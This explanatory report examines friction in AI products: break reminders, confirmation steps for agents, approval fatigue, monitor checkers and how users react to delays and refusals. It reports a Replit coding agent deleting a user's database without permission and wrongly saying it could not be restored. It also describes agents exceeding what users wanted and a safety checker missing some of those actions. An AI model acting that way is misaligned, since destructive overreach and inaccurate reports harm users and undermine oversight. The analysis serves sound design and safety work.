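Break reminders slow the conversation rather than a particular choice. They are for people who talk to a chatbot for hours, especially a companion chatbot, which is built to act as a friend or partner. In August 2025, OpenAI began asking users in long ChatGPT sessions whether it was a good time for a break. Users can carry on with one tap.

California requires break reminders for users known to be minors, but not for adults. Its companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default show a notice at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The notice reminds the user to take a break and states that the chatbot isn't human.

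In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that would require providers to remind anyone who used such a service continuously for more than two hours to pause, for instance with a pop-up message. The details can change, so companies should work from the final text.

Both triggers depend on how long someone talks continuously, which is a poor measure of how much they use the chatbot. A fifteen-year-old who talks to a companion for two hours and fifty minutes every evening spends almost 20 hours a week with it but never reaches California's three-hour threshold. A trigger based on total daily use would apply to him if its threshold were low enough.

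The closest evidence comes from social media and phone use. Chen and Gero summarise studies of goal reminders, time limits and lockouts, which reduced distraction and mindless scrolling but also annoyed people. A break reminder should be expected to do less than a lockout because people can ignore it. Twitter's prompt before offensive replies lost some of its effect with each showing as people got used to it, and a reminder that appears every evening has the same problem. If most people dismiss the message within a second, they are no longer reading it.

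Break reminders may be most risky for some of the users who stay longest. Someone describing suicidal thoughts needs a person to talk to, and a cheerful suggestion to take a break could feel like being turned away. A service that detects such a conversation should replace the reminder with details of a crisis line.

A company could measure the effect of break reminders by randomly assigning users to get one after one hour, after three hours, or not at all. It should compare total use over several weeks rather than session length, because some users may close the app at the reminder and return ten minutes later.

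## Confirmation steps when an AI agent acts

When an AI assistant only answers questions, the person decides whether to act. The café owner can read advice about two applicants and do nothing. An agent can send the job offer itself, so friction has to come before the agent acts or leave time to reverse the action. The usual method is a confirmation step.

Agents take many small actions in quick succession, and most of them hardly matter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its Claude models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where people can usually undo a change. The share of irreversible actions would presumably be higher for an agent that handles a shop's payments.

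Long stretches of work are also hard to supervise. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a typical stretch between stops lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. To check every action in one of those, a user would have to watch the whole time.

### Where a purchase could stop

Suppose the café owner tells an agent that her coffee grinder has broken. She wants the same model or something close, for under $1,500, by Friday. The agent can use a web browser and her saved card.

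| Stage | What the agent does | Can she undo it? | What she would need to see if it stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Works out what she wants | Nothing has happened yet | The limits it will work to, including what counts as "close" |
| Search | Reads shops' pages | Nothing to undo | Nothing, so a stop here wastes her time |
| Choice | Picks a grinder | Yes | The runner-up, and how price, delivery and warranty differ |
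| Account | Gives the shop her name, address and phone number | Not fully | Which shop gets which details |
| Payment | Pays with her card | Only if the shop agrees | Seller, model, quantity, total with delivery, address, arrival date and refund terms |
| Afterwards | Checks the order | Only if the shop agrees | The shop's own confirmation |

Two stops are probably enough here. At the start, the agent can easily correct a wrong guess by asking a question, because it hasn't yet built anything on that guess. It can skip the question if her instruction was clear. The stop before payment matters more because the final price and delivery date aren't known until then. She also can't count on a consumer's right to withdraw, because she is buying for a business.

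In its *Release notes* (2026), OpenAI tells people who let its agent pay with a saved card that approval alone doesn't confirm an order and that they should check with the merchant.

A confirmation screen before payment does little good if it only asks whether to continue. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky wants the screen to show the recipient, the exact change being made, the money or data at stake and the consequences. He also wants the person to have a visible way to refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to somebody with different authority. If the only options are "yes" and "cancel", an owner who doubts only the delivery date has to abandon the purchase or ignore the doubt.

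### What happens when the agent asks all day

By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. The company calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The same habituation weakened Twitter's prompt before offensive replies, but a programmer may see more requests in an hour than a Twitter user saw prompts in six weeks.

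The 93% approval rate doesn't prove inattention by itself, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 93% of proposed actions if 93% of them were fine. To tell careful approval from fatigue, we would need to know how many bad actions got through and how long people looked at each request, and Anthropic didn't publish either figure.

Its study of autonomy shows how people change their habits with practice.

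| | New users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions that run with no manual approval | About 20%, among people with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Stretches of work that the user interrupts | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9% |

Anthropic takes this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the figures have other explanations. Someone who has switched off approvals can only intervene by interrupting, so a rise in interruptions needn't mean closer supervision. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction, as the company acknowledges. People who use a coding agent 750 times probably trusted it from the start. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). These figures don't show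 how often anyone caught a dangerous action in time.

For customer-built agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper estimates because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. People were therefore least involved in the tasks where errors are probably hardest to spot, partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

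Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that approving an agent's actions also weakens a person's ability to judge them. She has to police the agent while wanting it to finish her work. Long, dense records appear faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan. Meanwhile, she does less of the underlying work herself and gets worse at judging it. Lisanne Bainbridge called this the "irony of automation" in 1983, meaning that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when she has to take over.

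This position paper reports no new experiment, and much of its evidence about agents comes from developers' accounts of their own work. It makes a stronger case for fatigue within a working day than for a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, and Anthropic's experienced users might be an example of it.

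Both sides think that requiring people to approve every action fails. Anthropic warns governments against mandating it, saying it would add friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, since it sells the agent and people prefer agents that interrupt them less. Mitchell and colleagues would use fewer stops and make each one require more thought.

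### Two hundred requests a day

If an agent sends its user 200 confirmation requests a day and she spends 10 seconds on each, reviewing them takes about 33 minutes. Ten seconds is enough to recognise a familiar request but seldom enough to work out what an unfamiliar one will do. Spending a minute on each would take three hours and twenty minutes, so she might as well do some of the work herself.

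Suppose one of the 200 actions is bad. Someone who approves them all without reading is right 199 times. She learns from almost every click that reading was unnecessary, and if the bad action does its damage weeks later, she may never connect it with her approval.

These approvals can still be worth having. If her time is worth $30 an hour, the 33 minutes cost about $17. If the bad action would cost $500 and she catches it one day in ten, she saves $50 a day on average, which passes the break-even rule.

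Asking less often could work much better. Suppose the agent asks about only ten of the 200 actions and she spends a minute on each, at a total cost of $5. If those ten include the bad action on nine days out of ten, and she catches it four times in five when they do, she stops it 72% of the time and saves $360 on average. These detection rates are invented, but with the same catch rate, ten careful requests would still be slightly better than 200 hurried ones even if the agent included the bad action only one day in ten.

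### Which actions need a step

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero suggest stricter checks on actions that are hard to reverse, such as making a financial trade, deleting a database or emailing an outsider, than on reversible ones, such as writing a draft or setting a flag in a database. They also consider how critical the task is and how easily someone can verify the result. A draft contract is easy to delete, but a user who can't tell whether it is sound may still need a lawyer to review it before she sends it.

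Whether people can undo an action depends partly on what they prepared beforehand. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's database without permission and told him that restoring it was impossible. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* recounts that the company's saved checkpoints made recovery possible. Designers should therefore determine in advance which actions people can reverse, and test the recovery, instead of relying on what the agent says at the time.

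Claude Code's auto mode sorts an agent's actions by whether they need a check. The agent can read and search files without asking, and can also edit files in the project folder, where people can review the changes through version control. A second AI model checks everything else in place of the person. If it blocks an action, the agent tries a safer route, and the person hears about it only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

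Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. In 52 real cases where the agent had gone further than the user wanted, the checker let 17% through, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker detected the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as consent. The company considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all requests, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews each action carefully.

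An agent has too few confirmation steps if damage comes from actions that never triggered one, and too many if people refuse hardly any of the requests they see. A designer can count how often people refuse or change each kind of request, and drop the step for kinds they almost always approve as is, unless a single mistaken action would be a disaster.

### One approval for one transaction

An approval can become outdated before the agent acts on it. Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves an agent's purchase of replacement machinery after a face scan confirms her identity. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet that increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. The scan still confirms who she is, but she hasn't approved the revised order.

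His remedy is to tie the approval to the transaction as she saw it. Before the agent pays, software compares the order with the approved version and cancels the approval if the supplier, address, total or payment instructions have changed materially. The approval also expires, for instance after five minutes. It covers only one payment, so another purchase that afternoon needs a new approval even if she is still logged in.

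This protection takes almost none of the user's time, since she hears nothing more unless a term changes. It also directly addresses the error that Anthropic's checker made most often. But if every small price change sends the request back to her, she will soon approve the repeats without looking. Approving a maximum total is better, because a grinder at $1,420 can then rise to $1,435 without another question. The five minutes should also start when she approves. If the agent asks at two o'clock and she is serving customers until six, the request can wait, as long as the agent checks the price again before she sees it.

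The system has to store both the approved order and the executed one, because a difference between them is a failure. Many repeat approvals for the same purchase suggest that the limits are too tight. Tsipursky has no data on how well any of this works. He proposes a simulation in which an agent quietly alters a term after approval, to check whether employees notice and whether the system cancels the approval.

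### Approving in batches

An agent can finish a whole piece of work and present the changes together, which is one of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues list. If 200 requests become ten batches of 20, the same 33 minutes allows more than three minutes per batch. Related items are also easier to judge side by side. If the agent orders milk from two suppliers for the same morning, the owner can see the duplicate in a list, but two separate requests an hour apart would each look normal.

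Batching approvals only works for actions that can wait, such as drafts, file changes and queued payments. It also makes it easy to approve one bad item along with 19 good ones in a single click. A designer can put the largest or most unusual item at the top and let the person reject one item without rejecting the rest.

If a batch of 40 takes no longer to review than a batch of five, the person is probably approving the list without reading it. The same is probably true if review times fall from month to month while the approval rate stays constant.

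### Holding an action so it can be undone

An agent can announce what it will do and then do it after a fixed time unless somebody objects. This suits actions that are usually right and would hold up other work if they had to wait for approval. IT Brew describes a similar system that CJ Combs, a consultant, set up for a cleaning company whose agent updates records of finished jobs. A second agent puts new records into a temporary store, and an employee gets a notice and can undo a suspected duplicate.

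A hold, like a withdrawal right, lets the purchase stand if the owner does nothing, so it has to last longer than she normally takes to notice a message. If she checks her phone every two hours and a notice can arrive at any moment, a 30-minute hold gives her a chance to object only a quarter of the time.

For money and messages, the hold must also come before the action. The security company Rubrik sells a tool that takes snapshots and can reverse an agent's changes to files and databases, but its head of AI, Devvret Rishi, told IT Brew that bank transfers and anything outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. A company can hold an email in an outbox for ten minutes, but once the email is sent, a snapshot can't remove it from a customer's inbox. For critical tasks inside the company, Avinash Rajeev of PwC recommends a fixed script of known steps that saves the original state to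 a file so staff can restore it.

If objections arrive after the window has closed, the window is too short. If nobody ever objects and few people open the notices, the hold only delays the action, and the designer should either ask for explicit approval or remove the hold.

### A reason, or a second person

The approver can also be asked to type a short answer before she goes ahead. Mitchell and colleagues suggest questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" For the grinder, she might write that the new one fits the old power supply, realise that she hasn't checked, and look. The answer also leaves a record for anyone who later investigates a mistake. At 30 seconds each, though, answers for all 200 requests would take an hour and forty minutes, so written answers suit only a few large decisions. If the same sentence appears repeatedly, people are pasting it in, just as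 a participant in Chen and Gero's experiment padded messages to reach the minimum length.

A second reviewer makes sense when one person's mistake could be very expensive. The second reviewer is less likely to be tired from the same run of requests and needn't have a stake in the result. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever oversees the agent not benefit from approving its output. If two people each miss three bad actions in ten and judge independently, both will miss only about one in eleven. If the second assumes that the first has checked, they will together miss close to three in ten. Signs of this include second approvals that arrive seconds after the first and a second reviewer who never disagrees. Reaching a second reviewer also takes time, and an owner who runs her cafés alone may have nobody to ask.

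Planted errors can test any of these designs. The company inserts known mistakes into the agent's requests, makes sure the software will never carry them out, and counts how many each person catches. With one planted error in every 100 requests, our user would meet ten in a five-day week. Her approvals are a meaningful check if she catches nine, but if she catches only two, she needs a break or fewer requests. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge staff, and that people may start working to improve their scores.

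### What the developers' rules ask for

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition, since replaced, told models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that an agent should fill in missing details by itself while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. Neither text requires an agent to stop before every irreversible act.

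The 29 October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec has clearer guidance on authorisation and a new passage on supporting human oversight and correction, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). It also changed the principle on controlling side effects from a root-level principle, which only OpenAI can set, to a user-level one, which a user can explicitly override, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* in the newsletter thezvi. The practical effect may be small, given how much users could already authorise. Under the new edition, the model should also check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection.

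Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several of the document's examples. Before booking a business trip to London, the model proposes limits of $4,000 and 24 hours, which it then must not exceed even if that would help the user. A model allowed to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking must still stop if the bank details look doubtful. If a user who has asked the model to keep him from ordering sweets on impulse requests a chocolate fondant, the model asks him one question and places the order if he confirms. It doesn't ask when he wants cupcakes for his child's class.

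The invoice example shows why an amount alone is a poor trigger for confirmation, since a $300 payment to the wrong account is still a loss. In the fondant example, the person chose the friction himself, which avoids most of the objection from autonomy.

All of this describes OpenAI's aims, and the company says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A business that needs a stop before every large payment should build it into the payment software, so that it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

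Thezvi writes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's equivalent document sets rules of action. This makes it harder to predict from Anthropic's principles alone when the agent will stop. Anthropic has published firmer rules for auto mode, in which a checker blocks more than twenty kinds of action by default, including mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to live systems. A request to "clean up my branches" (old copies of code) doesn't authorise a mass deletion, and the checker treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction. Users can edit the list of blocked actions.

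Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and seeking approval before acting in 11%. The company cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

### What people want to keep for themselves

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task. Each person judged nine of the survey's 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. Overall, the answers leaned almost equally toward the two extremes, with most people somewhere in between.

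| Area | Wanted AI to do the entire task | Wanted AI to do none of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Personal finance | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 10.0% | 31.8% |
| All nine areas | 15.0% | 16.0% |

Confirmation steps are hard to design for personal finance because nearly one person in five wants no help from an agent, while a similar share wants to hand over everything. Acting without asking gives the first group help they didn't want, and asking about everything annoys the second.

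People who wanted some help then described in their own words how the AI should provide it. In 8.8% of the usable answers, they explicitly kept the right to review, approve, choose or override. One person wanted an agent to arrange appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another would let it work alone except on "major changes". The 8.8% probably understates how many wanted a final say, because the question didn't mention approval.

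The survey also suggests that this wish could weaken with use. Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted more automation when they trusted the AI more and when they had already used AI for the same task. That fits the growth in automatic approval among Claude Code's users, although a single survey about imaginary tasks can't show whether anyone's preferences changed. The participants were also unusually comfortable with AI, since 62% felt positive about it and more than half used chatbots at least once a day.

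An agent can't determine what counts as a major change for a particular person, but it can ask before the first task. The café owner might answer that she wants to see anything over $500, any new supplier and every message to her staff. The agent should ask her again after a few months, when she knows which requests she actually reads.

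## Whether users leave a service that slows them

The café owner can tell her agent to ask about anything over $500, but she can also switch to another company's agent that never asks. If she switches, the confirmation step no longer protects her, and the company that built it loses a customer. A company thinking of adding friction on its own needs to know how often this happens.

### Four ways to react

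Suppose the owner's AI assistant waits a day before it takes over anyone's hiring. She can accept the delay, switch it off, take this one request elsewhere, or stop using the assistant permanently.

| Reaction | What the owner does | What the company sees | How to measure it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting it | Waits, then goes ahead or changes her mind | A request that she confirms or withdraws | Share of delayed requests that people come back to and settle |
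| Switching it off | Removes the delay in the settings, or splits the job into small requests that don't trigger it | A changed setting, or a run of similar small requests | Share of users with the delay off after a month |
| Taking one request elsewhere | Gets another service to do the hiring, but returns tomorrow to order milk | A request that she never came back to | Ask a random sample of people a week later who did the job |
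| Leaving for good | Stops using the service | An account that goes quiet | Give the delay to a random group and compare its activity with everyone else's months later |

Requests that users take to another service are the hardest to count, because the company can't tell them from changes of mind. In both cases, the owner asks for the handover, meets the delay and never returns to the request. If a company counts every abandoned request as a success, it will include some handovers that a rival carried out.

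Users who turn off the friction are easier to observe than users who leave. Some Claude Code users, for example, stop approving actions by hand. A company can also remove the friction for everyone, as Twitter did with its Quote Tweet prompt.

People leave services for many reasons, so a company has to compare slowed users with similar users who weren't slowed. If 4% of users without a delay leave within three months and 6% of users with one do, the delay accounts for two of the six percentage points. The company would need nearly 1,900 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Most experiments on AI friction are far smaller and last about an hour, so they can help researchers study how people react to a design, but not whether they would leave because of it.

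Leaving isn't always a failure. If the café owner gives up on the assistant and reads the applications herself, the delay has worked.

### What people like and what they regret

Ratings are the easiest evidence to collect, and they tend to be worse for designs that add friction. In the experiment by Buçinca and two colleagues, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that best kept them from following bad advice. Reactions were more mixed among the designers in *Drag or Traction*. One called the friction "like a game" and another found it "liberating", but a third designer rejected it. *Drag or Traction* suggests telling people what the friction is for and having the AI do some of the extra work.

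People also give lower ratings to assistants that are merely less agreeable. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an objective chatbot with a baseline version and two flattering ones in discussions of people's opinions. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective chatbot 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than the others for respect and 0.5 to 0.6 points lower for satisfaction. An assistant that questions a plan to automate hiring might get similarly low ratings, although being slowed down is a different annoyance from being disagreed with.

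*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, is the largest study of how people rate conversations in which they hand over their judgement. It used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude by "disempowerment potential", the risk that a user comes away with false beliefs, lets the AI make their moral judgements, or lets it take decisions that depend on their values. A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

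Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds.

Ratings were much lower than average when there were signs that users had acted on the AI's moral verdicts or scripts. In many of these conversations, users expressed regret. In the main sample, some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

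These ratings suggest that people like an assistant that decides for them, at least until something goes wrong, so a service that slows them starts at a disadvantage. The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody in the study faced a delay. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and the ratings don't show how the same user would have rated a more restrained reply. People who choose to rate a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

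Raw ratings don't directly determine a model's behaviour either. Companies often use a preference model to score possible replies, and train the assistant to give the kind that score well. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to get it to take over the user's judgement. Picking the replies that an Anthropic preference model scored highest barely changed the share that took over, so the preference model did little to encourage or discourage deciding for people.

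### What people do after a refusal

Users who rate one answer poorly won't necessarily leave a service. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 599 people 18 answers each from an AI system. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the 18 were refusals. People rated unexplained refusals about 1.2 on a five-point scale. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. But their overall rating of the system, which included whether they meant to use it again, didn't differ significantly between the groups.

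Explaining a refusal raised its rating from 1.23 to 1.91 when people got only two refusals, but made no clear difference when they got four. A company that frequently adds friction shouldn't rely on a good explanation to make up for it. People with a strong need for definite answers were less forgiving, and rated the system that never refused about 0.4 points higher than the systems that did.

The AI in this experiment refused because it lacked information or had found conflicting information, and people may forgive that more easily than a refusal based on a company rule. The participants also had no personal stake in the questions.

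Chatbots answer with some randomness, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, treated this as a natural experiment. He took public logs of real conversations with 15 models, kept those that began with a somewhat risky request, and compared how often people sent another message after a refusal and after an answer.

He had enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a group of users. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. In the other six there was no clear effect. The effect depended on the users as well as the model. With GPT-4o, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 7.6 points among general users but only 2.9 among a sample chosen for risky requests.

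Kireyev found that people using one model, Koala-13b, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. Once he compared similar requests, the gap shrank to about 3 points, because people who make risky requests are less likely to continue anyway. A company that delays only large decisions could likewise mistake differences between users for an effect of the delay if it simply compared delayed requests with the rest.

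People who keep using a service after a refusal haven't necessarily accepted it, though an activity count could make them look like loyal customers. Among one group of GPT-3.5 users, a refusal seemed to make another message more likely, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Of all the messages after refusals, 41% were empty, which made the model try again and often produced the content it had just refused. Of the written messages, 78% repeated the request or pushed harder.

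The study measures whether a user sends one more message. The logs don't record whether someone who stops comes back the next day or switches to a rival service. Kireyev also warns that the users of these research platforms were mostly enthusiasts and testers.

He cites an older study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress, and 90% followed three or fewer. These figures describe only the customers who left, so they don't show how likely a customer is to leave after a failure. If 20 customers in 1,000 abandoned the chatbot and 9 of them did so after one failure, the figure would be 45% even if hundreds of others had met a failure and stayed.

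### How easy it is to switch

Developers who build on AI models can switch between them very easily and quickly. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares two measurements of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies' models. Between May and September 2025, closed models, which outsiders can't download and run, handled about 80% of the traffic, although they cost several times as much as open models that performed nearly as well. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories handled only 23%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and total use of the closed models was still rising, but many customers were clearly willing to use something else.

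The same paper mentions a startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek because of the price difference. A business that can change models to save money can also change them to avoid a delay.

Other users find a particular model hard to replace. When OpenAI set out to retire GPT-4o, users started a campaign called Keep4o to save it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified the reasons given in their posts, and 17% of those reasons were the lack of an equivalent alternative. Users this attached to one model might complain about a delay but stay, so the number of complaints may not predict how many people will leave.

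### No direct comparison with refusal

No published experiment seems to have compared a delay with a refusal of the same request and then tracked which users left. The closest is a study by Zheng and colleagues, which asked people how willing they would be to use a chatbot again. People were least willing after a bare refusal, but the study didn't test a delay. What people say about using a service again may also differ from what they do.

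The missing experiment would randomly assign users to one of three versions of an assistant. When a user asked to hand over a whole class of decisions, one version would comply, another would wait a day and the third would refuse. The company would then follow all the users for several months and ask a sample what eventually happened to the decision.

Kireyev's method might be an easier way to start. He suggests that it would work for any feature that varies between replies to the same request. Models don't always advise people to sleep on a decision, so a company could take nearly identical requests and compare what users did when the reply gave this advice and when it didn't. This could measure the effect of friction in an answer's wording, but not of a timer, which works the same way every time.

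### Ten decisions in a row

Until somebody runs the experiment, a calculation can at least show which numbers matter. All the rates here are assumptions.

Suppose 1,000 users each ask an assistant to take over a decision. If the assistant adds friction, 20 of them (2%) leave for a service without it and hand the decision over there. Of the 980 who stay, 5% reconsider, so 49 handovers don't go ahead as planned. If the assistant refuses instead, 900 people hand the decision over elsewhere and 100 drop the idea, so refusal affects about twice as many handovers as friction does.

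The ranking could change over time, because a service can't influence people who have left. Suppose the same users face ten such decisions in a row, and that friction loses 2% of the remaining users each time. The total number of reconsidered handovers is

1,000 × 0.05 × (0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 448.

For refusal, the total depends on how many of the 900 come back with their next decision. If they all do, refusal stops 100 handovers each time, or 1,000 in all. If none do, it stops 100, then 10, then 1, for a total of 111. Call r the share of remaining users who leave for good after each refusal. The total is then

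100 × (1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … + (1 − r)⁹).

| Users who leave for good after each refusal | Handovers that refusal stops over ten decisions | Handovers reconsidered with friction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1,000 | 448 |
| 5% | 803 | 448 |
| 10% | 651 | 448 |
| 20% | 446 | 448 |
| 50% | 200 | 448 |
| 90% | 111 | 448 |

The ranking changes when refusal loses about 20% of the remaining users each time. Below that, refusal stops more handovers.

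The share of users lost to friction matters less in this example. In the last row, where everyone who takes a request elsewhere stays away, friction could drive away up to about 30% of users per decision and still do better than refusal. But if both measures drove away equal shares of users, refusal would always do better, because it changes more minds among those who remain.

A permanent loss of 20% of users after every refusal seems high. It is more than the largest drop Kireyev found in the chance of sending at least one more message, and some people who end a conversation will come back. If each refusal loses only 5% of users, friction would have to make about 9% of people reconsider each time, instead of 5%, to match refusal. If habituation reduces the share who reconsider by a tenth with each decision, friction's total drops from 448 to 297, and refusal would have to lose about a third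 of its users each time to do worse.

So friction may not stop more handovers than refusal does, even though it keeps more users. A company might still prefer friction, because after ten decisions it would have kept 817 of the 1,000 users, while refusal would have kept 599 even if it lost only 5% each time. Counting handovers also treats every one as a mistake. Some of the people a refusal stops would have been better off delegating, whereas a delay lets people make that judgement themselves.

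### A wait that every firm has to impose

The owner would have less reason to switch if every service made her wait. Britain has required such a wait in crypto since October 2023, when firms marketing cryptoassets to UK consumers began having to give first-time investors a 24-hour cooling-off period. Sheldon Mills of the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, said that "research shows many regret making a hasty decision", according to Blockworks' *UK Regulator's New Crypto Rules Include 'Cooling-off Period' for Investors*. People who promote crypto outside the permitted routes risk up to two years in prison, a fine or both.

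PwC explains that when a new customer asks to see a direct offer, which is marketing that lets her respond and invest, the firm must wait at least 24 hours before showing it. Firms must also show her a personalised risk warning and assess whether the investment is appropriate for her.

A customer who leaves one firm because of the wait faces another 24 hours at the next, since the rule applies to anyone new to a firm. Switching to another law-abiding firm therefore can't shorten her wait and can lengthen it. If she leaves the first firm after 20 hours, she waits 44 in total.

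It also places the delay oddly. Someone who has owned crypto for years has to wait when she tries a new firm, but a beginner who invested £50 last week doesn't have to wait when she returns to the same firm to invest £5,000. An AI rule modelled on this would delay the café owner's first request to a service, even if it was for a menu, but not the hiring request a month later.

The FCA reviewed how a sample of firms apply the rules and published examples of good and poor practice in August 2024 (Financial Institutions News, 2024). PwC notes that every firm in the sample had introduced a wait of at least 24 hours. Good practice included telling new customers clearly about the wait and showing the risk warning without distractions. But some firms didn't tell customers why they were waiting, according to the Crypto Council for Innovation, which promotes the industry. Firms can't compete by dropping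 the delay, but they may still differ in how seriously they present it.

The review covered compliance. No published evaluation seems to show whether the wait led fewer people to buy crypto or to regret buying it. Comparing sales before and after October 2023 wouldn't settle this, since demand for crypto rises and falls with its price. A better measure would be the share of people who ask for an offer and don't return after 24 hours, along with a survey of what they did with the money. Some of them may have bought from a seller who ignores the rules, much as Americans near a state border can avoid a wait for a gun.

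In the calculation above, a common rule that stopped all leaving would raise the number of reconsidered handovers only from 448 to 500, because friction drove away just 2% of users each time. If it had driven away 20% each time, the total would have been about 179, and the rule would nearly triple it. A common rule is therefore most valuable for friction that people dislike enough to leave. For a mild delay, it may not be worth passing a law.

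A rule for AI would also be harder to enforce than one for crypto firms, because anyone with the right equipment can run an open model without a built-in delay. The growth of other models on OpenRouter suggests that many developers would know how to find one.

### People who choose to be slowed

Some people seek out friction. The phone app One sec interrupts users when they open an app they have chosen to limit, such as a social media app. It shows a short breathing exercise, then lets them continue to the app or close it.

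In a six-week study of 280 users of the app one sec, people opened their chosen apps 57% less, TIME reported. Part of the fall came from people changing their minds during the exercise, which happened in about 36% of attempts. The rest came from people trying to open the apps less often. *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app*, a dissertation on one sec, reports that users also became more satisfied with their phone use, and that an online experiment with 500 people supported the results. In the AI experiments, by contrast, the most effective friction got the worst ratings. The obvious difference is that one sec's users had chosen to be slowed down.

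They also seem to keep using it. The dissertation followed 1,039 users for an average of 13 weeks. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) also studied 1,039 users, and surveyed 249 of them about why they chose to add friction and how they set it up.

This evidence has three weaknesses. People who install a blocker already want to use their phones less, so the results don't show how other people would react to the same delay. People who try the app for a day and delete it are less likely to appear in a long-term study, which makes users seem more likely to keep using the app than they are. And Frederik Riedel, who makes one sec, co-wrote the 2024 study.

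Still, it shows that a delay can be the reason people choose a product. An AI company could find out how many of its own users feel this way by offering an optional one-day delay on large handovers and counting how many turn it on and still have it on three months later. The number may be small, because people who are calm when they set up an account tend to underestimate how strongly they will feel later.

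One sec also deals with switching in a way that an AI company can't. It runs on the phone, outside the apps it slows, so a user who lists two rival chatbots gets the same pause whichever she opens. The café owner could do this, but One sec would interrupt her before she asked for a cake recipe as well as before she handed over her hiring. A tool that interrupted only the handovers would have to read everything she typed to any assistant, and she might reasonably object.

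## Slowing the handover of decisions to AI: a worked case

The café owner mainly risks her own business when she hands her hiring over to AI, but a mayor who hands over a city's budget puts every resident at risk, and few of them will hear about the decision.

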